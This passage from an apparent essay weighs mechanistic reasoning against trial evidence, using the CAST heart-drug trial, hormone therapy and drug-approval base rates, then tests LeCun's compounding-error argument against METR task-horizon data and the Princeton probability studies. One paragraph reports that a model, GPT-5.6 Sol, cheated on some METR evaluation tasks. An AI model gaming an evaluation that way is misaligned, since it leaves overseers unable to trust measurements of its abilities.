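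Earlier trials had also given some warning. Beta-blockers, an older class of drug, did reduce deaths after heart attacks, but they have many effects besides steadying the rhythm. No trial of any other rhythm drug had found a significant benefit, and several had found no trend towards one. NIH lists reasons to discount those trials: most were small, they had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, and they may have used the wrong drugs or doses. These criticisms were fair, but supporters of almost any theory could say the same about trials that disappointed them.

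The favourable observations had a flaw too. Patients whose doctors could find a drug that suppressed their abnormal rhythms lived longer than patients whose doctors could not. David Rind, then a junior doctor, recalls in Sensible Medicine's *Most Important* asking the specialists how they knew they weren't just identifying people who would have lived longer anyway. His question was probably justified, because in a later analysis of one group of trial patients, those whose extra beats disappeared on the lowest dose of the first drug had about two-thirds of the others' risk of death or cardiac arrest.

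### The trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began with a pilot study of about 500 patients, which ran from 1982 to 1986. It showed that a large trial was feasible but was too small to measure an effect on deaths. Pratt, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991), in *Avoiding interpretive pitfalls when assessing arrhythmia suppression after myocardial infarction*, examined the 100 pilot patients on placebo. After one recording of the heartbeat, 27% of them had at least 70% fewer extra beats; after six recordings, 48% did. Extra beats vary a great deal from day to day, so a doctor who gave one of these patients a real drug could easily have credited the drug with the improvement.

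The full trial, CAST, started in June 1987 at 27 centres. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and who had at least six extra beats an hour with mild symptoms or none. Each patient tried the study drugs before randomisation. *Preliminary report* (1989) records that by the end of March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients, and that one of the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. The investigators randomly assigned only those 1,727 to that drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which they were taking.

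The trial tested the one step in the argument that doctors had taken for granted, that suppressing extra beats would save lives. The investigators had already seen the drugs suppress extra beats in these patients, so if the drugs then failed to save lives, the reason could not be that they hadn't suppressed the beats.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board was surprised to find that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped giving the two drugs. NEJM Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months.

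| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The difference amounts to one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. The largest excess was in deaths from abnormal rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent. The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, and changed the protocol to recruit patients at higher risk. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they stopped that part early as well, because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on moricizine and there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

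The difference in total deaths is about four standard errors from zero. By Goodman's formula, such a result can multiply the odds that the drugs are harmful by up to about 2,600. A doctor who had thought there was a 5% chance that they raised mortality could therefore end up more than 99% sure that they did. The artefact rate matters less here than it did for homeopathy, because the trial was randomised and blinded and it is hard to misjudge whether somebody has died. Stopping a trial early tends to exaggerate an effect, but it is unlikely to have created one this large. Unlike the chemical case against homeopathy, the argument for the heart drugs was not strong enough to outweigh such a result.

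Howick repeats an estimate that rhythm drugs killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. That looks too high for encainide and flecainide alone. Their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them when the news broke. If 200,000 people had faced the extra risk found in CAST, about 10,000 would have died from it over ten months. The actual number may have been lower, because many of them were taking the drugs for other conditions, but even a fraction of that number would be a disaster for a treatment meant to save lives.

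### Which step failed

CAST showed that the drugs did some harm that outweighed any benefit from suppressing extra beats. It did not show that extra beats are harmless, and it gave little indication of what the harm was. Two years later the investigators still described the mechanism as unknown.

The likely explanation is re-entry. In healthy muscle, an electrical signal passes through the heart once and dies out, because the cells it has just passed cannot fire again immediately. In muscle that is short of blood, signals travel slowly and unevenly. Flecainide slows them further by blocking the channels that let sodium into heart cells. A signal can then take so long to get round a damaged patch that the cells it has already passed have recovered and fire again. The signal may keep circling until the heart stops beating effectively. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou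 and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a coherent account of what happened in CAST.

There is some evidence for the idea that these drugs are more dangerous when heart muscle is short of blood. Non-Q-wave heart attacks, named for a feature missing from the electrical trace, tend to leave more living muscle with a poor blood supply than other heart attacks do. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in CAST patients who had had this type, but only by 1.7 in the others (p = 0.03). A comparison between subgroups is weak evidence by itself, but experiments on dogs, reviewed in *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, also support this. Flecainide caused dangerous rhythms at ordinary therapeutic concentrations when the dogs' hearts were acutely short of blood, but only at concentrations about twenty times higher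 in dogs whose heart attacks had healed.

So the argument from mechanism was right about one effect of the drugs but omitted another effect on the same hearts. In the terms of "Probing the Improbable", this was an error in the model. Maloney observes that beta-blockers improved survival, apparently without suppressing extra beats, which suggests that suppressing them was also a poor surrogate for survival.

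Doctors knew before CAST that these drugs could sometimes make rhythms worse, and the labels warned of it, but they had not noticed how often this happened. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that drug companies had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide, with no indication of the danger. CAST revealed it with about 730 patients on the drugs, because it had a placebo group. When a heart patient dies suddenly, the disease looks like the cause, and without a comparison group nobody can see that more patients are dying this way than would without the drug.

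Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, draws on a history by the philosopher Bennett Holman that gives another account of why the argument was so persuasive. According to Holman, experts disagreed about the theory from the start. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent, wrote that only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. But the Food and Drug Administration and the drug companies held a conference on whether new drugs had to reduce deaths or only extra beats. The speakers mostly favoured the industry's position, and the conference decided that reducing extra beats was enough. Companies then promoted the theory through seminars, reprints and repeated publication of the same studies.

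If Holman is right, we can learn less from this case about how far careful experts can trust a mechanism, because many careful experts did not trust this one. The case does show that agreement among experts can be a poor guide to how sound an argument is, since doctors who attended the same seminars do not check it independently.

### Hormone replacement and the murder rate

The history of hormone replacement therapy (HRT), which gives oestrogen to women after the menopause, suggests that an argument from mechanism is not safe even when observations of patients support it. Howick describes a 1987 study that compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen with 3,437 who did not, over ten years or more. The women on HRT had lower death rates from every cause except cancer. Researchers also had a mechanism, because they thought oestrogen reduced fats in the blood, widened blood vessels and made clots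 less likely, which should protect the heart.

In 2002 a large randomised trial found that women on HRT had higher rates of coronary heart disease, stroke and breast cancer. Some researchers have since proposed that HRT protects the heart only in women aged 50 to 59, and many of the women in the trial were over 60. Others dispute this. Even if it is true, HRT probably harms older women, whom the mechanism was also supposed to protect.

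In the earlier studies, women who did not take HRT were also more likely to be murdered. No one thinks that oestrogen tablets prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways, such as wealth or where they lived, and these differences could affect heart disease too. The inference that exposed this problem is itself an argument from mechanism. It is strong because we can be much surer that a hormone does not prevent murder than that it protects arteries.

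The observations and the mechanism were also less independent than they seemed. Once doctors believe that a treatment works, researchers look for a reason, and the human body is complicated enough that they can usually find one.

### Good evidence that doctors resisted

The opposite mistake is to reject sound observations because nobody can explain them. In Vienna in the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer women died of childbed fever when doctors disinfected their hands before attending births. Most doctors rejected his findings, and more mothers died as a result. The doctors were arguably unconvinced because the germ theory of disease, which would have explained the findings, did not yet exist.

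Barry Marshall and Robin Warren met similar resistance in the 1980s when they proposed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes stomach ulcers. In this case doctors had a reasonable argument against the claim, since they believed that bacteria could not live in stomach acid. But the argument did not account for an enzyme the bacterium makes, which neutralises the acid around it.

Doctors often accept treatments without an explanation of how they work. Aspirin and general anaesthesia are the usual examples, and Howick adds deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to control the tremors of advanced Parkinson's disease. Researchers have not established how it works.

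### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Philosophers have drawn conflicting lessons from these cases. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that showing that one thing causes another in medicine normally requires establishing both that the two are correlated and that some mechanism linking them can account for the correlation. *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013), which Russo and Williamson co-wrote, defends this thesis, mainly on the grounds that correlations have many sources. Bread prices in Britain and the sea level in Venice have risen together, but no amount of data would persuade us that one causes the other, because we know that nothing connects them. The paper makes the same point about Leibovici's prayer trial.

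They also cite the cholera epidemic of 1892, which struck Hamburg but largely spared Altona, just downstream. Both cities drew their water from the same river, but Altona filtered its water through sand. Despite this correlation, some people doubted that filtering helped. Robert Koch, who had identified the cholera bacterium, proposed that the sand removed it, and bacteria counts before and after filtering supported him. The German government then adopted his view.

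The thesis conflicts with the official rankings that many doctors use to weigh evidence. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine places "mechanism-based reasoning" at the lowest of its five levels. GRADE, a widely used grading system, initially rates randomised trials as high quality, observational studies as low, and anything else as very low. Clarke and colleagues object that in practice reviewers ignore evidence at the lowest level whenever they have a trial, even a poor one.

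Howick replies that Semmelweis and Helicobacter count against Russo and Williamson, because in both cases there was good comparative evidence and it would have been better to act on it before anyone knew the mechanism. CAST supports him, since doctors were right to stop prescribing the drugs in April 1989 even though nobody could say how they were killing people.

Defenders of the thesis answer that one needs to establish only that some mechanism exists, without knowing its details. A trial can do this if it is good enough to rule out bias, chance and other explanations. This answer protects the thesis from the counterexamples but makes it much weaker. Howick objects that if a trial can itself show that there must be a mechanism, the trial was enough on its own.

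Who is right seems to make no practical difference for a trial like CAST, but it does matter when the evidence is only moderately strong. For instance, the International Agency for Research on Cancer reviewed two large studies that linked the heaviest mobile-phone use to certain cancers. It judged the evidence for a mechanism weak, so it neither accepted nor ruled out a causal link. A reviewer who counted only the studies of phone users might well have gone further towards accepting one.

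### Howick's two conditions

Howick gives two reasons for doctors to be careful with mechanisms, though he does not conclude that they should ignore them. It is hard to identify all the mechanisms a treatment will affect, since even a partial chart of human metabolism comes with dozens of notes about what is unknown. It is also hard to predict how a known mechanism will respond to interference. Researchers have listed 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Sildenafil did poorly in trials for high blood pressure, but it caused erections in the men who took it and was later sold as Viagra.

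He therefore proposes two conditions that an argument from mechanism should meet before anyone relies on it:

1. Knowledge of the mechanism is "not incomplete". Researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome and have established how they behave under treatment.
2. The argument takes explicit account of the fact that the mechanisms are complex and work only with some probability.

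His example of an argument that passes is radiotherapy for large goitres. A goitre is a swelling of the thyroid gland, and a large one can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Strong evidence shows that radiotherapy shrinks goitres. Clinical studies have found that it is generally safe and does not make patients worse in some unexpected way, although it can cause swelling at first. Because reducing an obstruction in a pipe lets more air through, radiotherapy should improve patients' breathing in the longer term. Researchers tested this in a trial, and patients' breathing did improve. Howick wonders whether the trial was ethical, given how predictable the result was.

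The example is convincing, but it relies partly on clinical studies, which provided the evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is safe. The argument from mechanism only had to show that a smaller goitre makes breathing easier, and the physics of that step is simple enough that surprises are unlikely.

The argument for the drugs would have failed Howick's test before CAST began. One objection to the first condition is that nobody knows what they have left out, and a cardiologist in 1985 might have said that the mechanism was complete. But the condition also requires that someone has established how the mechanism behaves under treatment, which can be checked in advance. Doctors had measured what encainide did to extra beats. They had no good measurement of what happened to the death rate when a drug removed those beats, and the trials that came closest had found no benefit.

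### Grading the evidence for each step

In *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, part of a handbook on the subject, Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018) accept that reasoning from mechanisms has misled doctors. For years, doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because a baby on its back might choke on vomit. Comparative studies later showed that this advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths. But Parkkinen and his colleagues argue that in many such cases there was "little more than a psychologically compelling story about a mechanism", which nobody had assessed. They recommend grading the quality of evidence of mechanism, as reviewers already do with trials, and considering both kinds of evidence together.

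This seems right, since measurements of how often babies choked in each position might have stopped the advice. Evidence of mechanism can also help patients directly. About 5% of people who took the HIV drug abacavir had a severe and sometimes life-threatening reaction, and doctors could not tell who was at risk. Researchers noticed that similar reactions to other drugs involved certain immune-system genes, so they searched those genes and found the variant responsible. Doctors now test for it before prescribing abacavir, and the reaction has become much rarer.

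Grading has limits, though. Parkkinen and colleagues admit that the evidence for the mechanism of dalcetrapib, a drug that improves the balance of cholesterol in the blood, was arguably good, yet a large trial found no effect on heart disease. A later analysis suggested that the drug had helped patients with one genetic variant and harmed those with another. Parkkinen and colleagues call this conclusion credible, but in a further trial of only patients with the favourable variant, dalcetrapib did not significantly reduce heart attacks and other cardiac events.

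The same difficulty arises today in deciding which patients the CAST result applies to. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have wrongly extended it to nearly everyone with a damaged heart. Most CAST patients had suffered a heart attack within the previous month, and more than a third of those on the drugs had received no treatment to restore blood flow. If the danger comes from heart muscle that is short of blood, flecainide might be safe for patients whose hearts have a good blood supply and pump normally. The re-entry evidence gives this idea some support.

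But that is again an argument from mechanism, backed by non-randomised studies. One series found similar long-term survival in patients with and without coronary disease, but it included only people who had taken flecainide for at least a year, so it left out anyone the drug had killed before then. In another, patients with obstructed arteries did considerably worse on drugs of this class than on an alternative. Karakasis and colleagues themselves say that the evidence should prompt new trials but not yet change practice.

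### How often plausible mechanisms succeed

People remember the disasters, so stories of failure don't tell us how often arguments from mechanism fail. Drug development offers something closer to a base rate. Companies rarely test a drug in people without some account of how it should help, and they usually have supporting results from cells or animals. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, estimate that only about 10% of clinical programmes end in approval. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* counts 37,377 pairings of a drug target with a non-cancer disease that had reached human trials. Of these, 4,564 (12%) had led to an approved treatment, though some of the rest are still in progress.

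Minikel and colleagues also used human genetics to test whether better evidence of mechanism improves a drug programme's odds. If people who inherit a variant of some gene are more prone to a disease, that is evidence that the gene's product helps cause the disease in humans, not just in mice. The researchers matched 29,476 pairings of drug target and disease against databases of such associations and found genetic support for 7.3%. Programmes with this support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from first trials to approval. The figure was 3.7 for associations from a catalogue of inherited disorders, where it is usually clearer which gene is responsible.

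Combining these figures gives rough absolute success rates. If 10% of all programmes succeed and about 7% have genetic support, then about 23% of programmes with that support succeed, compared with about 9% of those without it. Good evidence about one step in the mechanism therefore more than doubles the chance of success, though roughly three in four programmes that have it still fail. The evidence shows that the target matters in the disease, but not that a drug will affect the target strongly enough, at the right time, and without other effects.

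There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Companies abandon drugs for commercial reasons as well as scientific ones. Approval is also an imperfect test of whether a mechanism was right, since regulators approved encainide and flecainide. Researchers discovered most of the genetic associations after the drug programmes had begun, so it is unclear how much choosing targets by their genetics would help in future, as *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions. However, King, Davis and Degner (2019) found in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* that the advantage held for later outcomes for inherited disorders.

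Still, a success rate of 10 to 25% seems a reasonable starting point for a claim that a treatment will work because of its mechanism, if nobody has yet tested the whole chain in patients. It would be a mistake to apply that figure to claims that something cannot work, because drug approval rates don't measure how often those claims are wrong. A drug succeeds only if every step works, and a single unknown effect can defeat it, whereas an argument for impossibility may need only one step that nothing can get round, such as the absence of any molecule of the remedy in a homeopathic dose.

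## Do errors compound with every word? Two predictions from how text is generated

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued that language models face an insurmountable obstacle. Because they produce text one token at a time, and each token carries some risk of error, he argues that a long answer is almost certain to go wrong. In 2023, researchers at Princeton started from the same fact about how models produce text but made the more modest prediction that models would do worse when the correct answer is an improbable string of words. LeCun's prediction has held up poorly so far, while the Princeton group's has held up well.

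### A small risk at every token

The most-cited version of LeCun's argument is in a paper from 2022, according to Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. Let e be the probability that a token introduces an error from which the answer cannot recover. Each token is then fine with probability 1 − e. If errors are independent, the probability that all n tokens are fine is

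P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The half-life is the length at which this probability falls to one half. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ = 1/2 and taking logarithms gives n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e). When e is small, −ln(1 − e) is almost equal to e, so

half-life ≈ ln 2 / e ≈ 0.693 / e

| Error rate per token | Half-life | Chance that 1,000 tokens are all fine | Chance that 10,000 tokens are all fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 tokens | 0.004% | about 2 in 10⁴⁴ |
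| 0.1% | 693 tokens | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 tokens | 90% | 37% |

A 69-token text is two or three sentences long, and a 693-token text is about a page. In 2023 talks, LeCun called models that generate text one token at a time "doomed".

The algebra is correct, and similar reasoning is often sensible. Ord and colleagues used it to show how small chances of error build up over a 30-step safety analysis. Miranda sets out three assumptions that must hold for the argument to apply to a language model. The error rate must be constant from one token to the next, errors must be independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely, and errors must be unrecoverable, so that nothing the model writes later can repair the answer.

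The definition of e already includes the last assumption, which makes the argument look stronger than it is. In the formula, e is the rate of mistakes that ruin the answer. This could be a thousand times lower than the rate of visible mistakes, which is perhaps one in every hundred tokens when a model works on a hard problem. Without an estimate of e, we can't use the formula to predict whether answers will start to fail after a page or after a shelf of books.

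The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of tokens in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, so the formula gives it a 0.004% chance of producing 1,000 tokens without an error. Its actual chance is about 50%, because all of its errors fall in one half of the tasks.

### Models that correct their mistakes

A model that works out 17 × 24 in a chain of thought might write 418, check the sum another way, and replace it with 408. The text then contains an error but the answer is right. To allow for this, Miranda suggests a chain with two states. At each step, an answer that is on track goes off track with probability e, and an answer that is off track returns with probability r. If pₜ is the probability of being on track after t steps, then

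pₜ₊₁ = (1 − e) pₜ + r (1 − pₜ)

With r = 0 this is LeCun's formula again. With any recovery at all, p settles at the value where as many answers leave the track as return to it. That means ep = r(1 − p), which gives

p = r / (e + r)

For e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, this is 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. If all answers start on track, the share on track falls very close to this level within 20 tokens and stays there however long the text becomes. Without recovery, the same error rate would leave 37% of answers on track after 100 tokens and almost none after 1,000.

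The 95% is the long-run share of steps that are on track, which is also the chance that a long answer is on track when it ends. The chance of writing a long text with no mistakes is still (1 − e)ⁿ. So recovery helps when only the final result matters, as with a sum or a computer program, but not when a mistake can't be undone, as when an agent has emailed the wrong person.

Most real tasks probably involve both recoverable and permanent mistakes. If a model errs on 1% of tokens and one error in a thousand is permanent, its chance of success halves about every 69,000 tokens, instead of every 69 if all errors were permanent. Success still falls exponentially with length, but slowly enough for the model to do a lot of useful work before it is likely to fail.

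A more careful form of LeCun's objection is that r may be small. After an unusual mistake, a model has to continue from text that no person would have written. Its training on human writing prepares it less well for such text, so one mistake might lead to several more. This objection has some merit, but the training text also contains many mistakes followed by corrections, and in reinforcement learning a model practises on its own output, mistakes included. These arguments from mechanism support opposite predictions, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

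An outside check can make recovery much easier. A model with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each token will practically never write a correct 10,000-token proof if nothing checks its work until the end. If a program instead checks each stretch of 100 tokens and makes the model redo any stretch that contains an error, the model can finish. Each attempt at a stretch is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so a stretch takes 2.7 attempts on average and the whole proof takes about 27,000 tokens. With these checks, the expected number of tokens written grows in proportion to the proof's length rather than exponentially.

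Lean, one such proof checker, is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof. It rejects any proof that contains an invalid step. In 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures, and Lean accepted long formal versions of the proofs. This is strong evidence that LeCun's formula does not describe a model working with a checker. It is much weaker evidence about a model working alone, because a finished proof does not show how many attempts failed.

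Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to the success rates of such systems on outputs of different lengths. If the chain with recovery fits better, LeCun's algebra is right but describes a different system from the one people use.

### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of success on long tasks. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its success rate. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve passes through 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

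The first results gave LeCun some support. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps, which is roughly the pattern compounding errors would produce.

Horizons then grew quickly. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements, using a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to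 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. Horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months.

If LeCun's formula were right, a 50% horizon would be a half-life, and the rate of fatal errors per hour of human work would have fallen about seventeenfold between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The formula allows this because it sets no lower limit on e. But then it shows only that each model usually fails beyond some length. That length can keep growing, so the formula gives no reason to think that long, correct answers are out of reach.

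The exact horizons are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January. Of these, 31 took people 8 hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them. Most of the human times in the November set are estimates too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

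Cheating can also distort the results. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated on some of the tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Still, even the lowest is hard to reconcile with a half-life of a page or so, since an agent typically writes many pages of code, commands and reasoning during such a task.

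### Are the errors constant and independent?

The pattern of failures is more informative than the horizons. METR normally runs a model six times on each task. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would turn out the same way about 3% of the time (2/64). On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. The tasks differ somewhat in length, which would raise the expected 3% but is unlikely to raise it to two-thirds. GPT-5 seems to have failed mainly because certain tasks were beyond its ability, rather than because of chance errors at individual tokens.

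*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) provides a second test. It uses results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how the difficulty of a task for AI changes with the time it takes a person. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly changes. With a constant error rate, a system that completed half of the 30-minute tasks would complete 95% of the 2-minute ones. The flat stretch is closer to what the chain with recovery predicts, but that chain does not fit the longer tasks. It predicts that success levels off for good, whereas beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

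Models seem to perform worse on real work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, which at first sight favours LeCun. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the real tasks that models completed were shorter than the estimates by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Faisal gives their lengths as about 16 minutes and 9 minutes respectively.

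These short horizons do not show that errors compound at a constant rate. If a model at OpenAI has an 80% chance of completing 16 minutes of work, a constant error rate would give it a 19% chance of completing 2 hours and a 4% chance of completing 4 hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. The comparison is rough, because the two figures may come from somewhat different sets of tasks and Naam adjusted the 16-minute figure. But success appears to fall much more slowly with length than LeCun's formula implies. The agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model), so success depends on the kind of work as well as its length.

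The ease of checking probably explains part of the gap between real work and METR's original tasks. A model can tell that it has gone wrong when its program fails a test, but it gets no comparable signal when it chooses an unpromising research question. In the chain, r should therefore be lower for work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks in METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

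Training could also explain these results. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use when a computer can score the answer, so models get more practice at such tasks. A model might do badly at choosing research questions because it never learned the skill, even if it is good at noticing its mistakes. The weakness is also not permanent. METR's staff placed recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when a year earlier models had been clearly below it.

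LeCun still says language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and founded a company to develop "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will change instead of which word comes next. He also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. That argument does not rely on (1 − e)ⁿ, so the evidence against the formula does not refute it.

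### When the right answer is improbable

In *Embers of Autoregression*, the Princeton group of McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what to expect of a system shaped by the problem of predicting internet text. Biologists reason in a similar way about animals. A Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, so one would expect it to remember places well, and it does so better than a related bird that relies less on stored seeds. McCoy and colleagues likewise expected a language model to retain traces of its training task, even when people use it for something quite different.

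They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity, and better when the correct output is a probable piece of text. They also predicted that the probability of the input would matter, but less. These predictions are surprising because they cover tasks in which probability ought to be irrelevant, such as decoding a simple cipher.

The reasoning behind the prediction about outputs uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

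P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher, only one sentence fits the coded message. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every other sentence and the second would make no difference. But a trained network is rarely certain, so it gives several sentences some probability, and the second factor helps to decide between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coded letters favour "owl" over "own" by 10 to 1, but that "own" is 1,000 times more likely than "owl" to follow "a bridge of their". The combined odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. GPT-4 did write "own" in this case. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system good at predicting text should tend to behave as though it made this calculation, not that it does so internally.

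To test the predictions, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve whatever the words are. They started with 100 ordinary sentences from a news site. For a less probable set, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length that kept the sentence grammatical. For the least probable set, they shuffled the words of those sentences, leaving the first and last in place. They then used an older model, GPT-2, to check that the sets differed in probability and that the coded versions the models would receive were about equally probable.

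The best-known result comes from rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a shuffled one. When asked to put a reversed list of words back in order, it scored 97% and 53%. The researchers also changed single words in ordinary sentences to make them odd but still grammatical. Both models restored the expected word more often than they gave the correct one. For instance, GPT-4 turned "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility".

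Common tasks were easier too, as these results for GPT-4 show:

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym from the first letters of words | 76% | Acronym from the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
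| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% | Sort numbers in descending order | 80% |

The last two rows serve as a control. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in internet text as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 was much worse at sorting in reverse alphabetical order. The two ways of sorting numbers are about equally common, and GPT-4's accuracy was almost the same for both. If sorting backwards were harder for GPT-4 in general, its accuracy should have dropped for numbers as well.

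Reading tokens instead of letters does not seem to explain why the models did badly. When McCoy and colleagues asked them to spell 1,000 words that each form a single token, both scored above 99%. Trouble with letters would also not explain why the same cipher is harder when the answer is an unlikely sentence, since the substituted words were the same length in both letters and tokens.

A better objection is that people make similar mistakes. A tired proofreader may read "own" for "owl". Any system that combines uncertain evidence with expectations about language should show the effect, whether or not it produces text one token at a time. So the results support the claim that training on text gives a model strong expectations, but they are much weaker evidence that generating one token at a time causes the effect.

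### Does the effect survive post-training?

McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-token prediction and left post-training for later work. They reasoned that post-training probably did less to shape a model's basic nature because it was much shorter. This guess became less reliable as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning.

In 2024 the same researchers repeated some of their tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. o1 did far better than earlier models on many tasks, especially rare versions of common ones, such as making an acronym from the second letters of words. This further training reduced the effect of probability but didn't remove it, since o1 was still more accurate when the answer or the task was probable, and needed fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

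The prediction applies only when a model makes some errors. A current model that decodes every message correctly would neither refute nor support it. Researchers would then have to use harder ciphers or compare how much reasoning the model needs. They should choose the measure in advance so that they can't keep changing the test until the effect appears.

### Why the modest prediction did better

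The Princeton group described its claims as having the form "X is harder than Y", not "LLMs can't do X", which made them much easier to test fairly. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 was far better at reversing words in its chat interface than in the version they tested. A single success would have refuted a claim that GPT-4 could not reverse words, but it doesn't refute the comparison, because a better prompt or interface can raise both scores and still leave a gap between them. Comparing two conditions in the same model also removes many artefacts, since a badly worded question should lower both scores.

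The prediction could also have been wrong. If GPT-4 had decoded ciphers with a reliable letter-by-letter procedure, as a careful person might, it would have scored about the same on all three sets of sentences. McCoy and colleagues could say where a difference should appear and where it should not, as with the sorting of numbers.

LeCun's formula also makes a testable prediction, since it specifies how success should fall with length. But the "doomed" conclusion required a value for e and some reason to think e would stay high. In Howick's terms, nobody had established how a model's errors behave once it has made them. The Princeton argument assumed only that training leaves a model with expectations about text and that the model is sometimes unsure of the answer, and researchers already had good evidence for both. However, it did not predict the size of the effect, and gave no reason to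 expect 13% rather than 40% on the shuffled sentences.

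## Can a next-word predictor plan?

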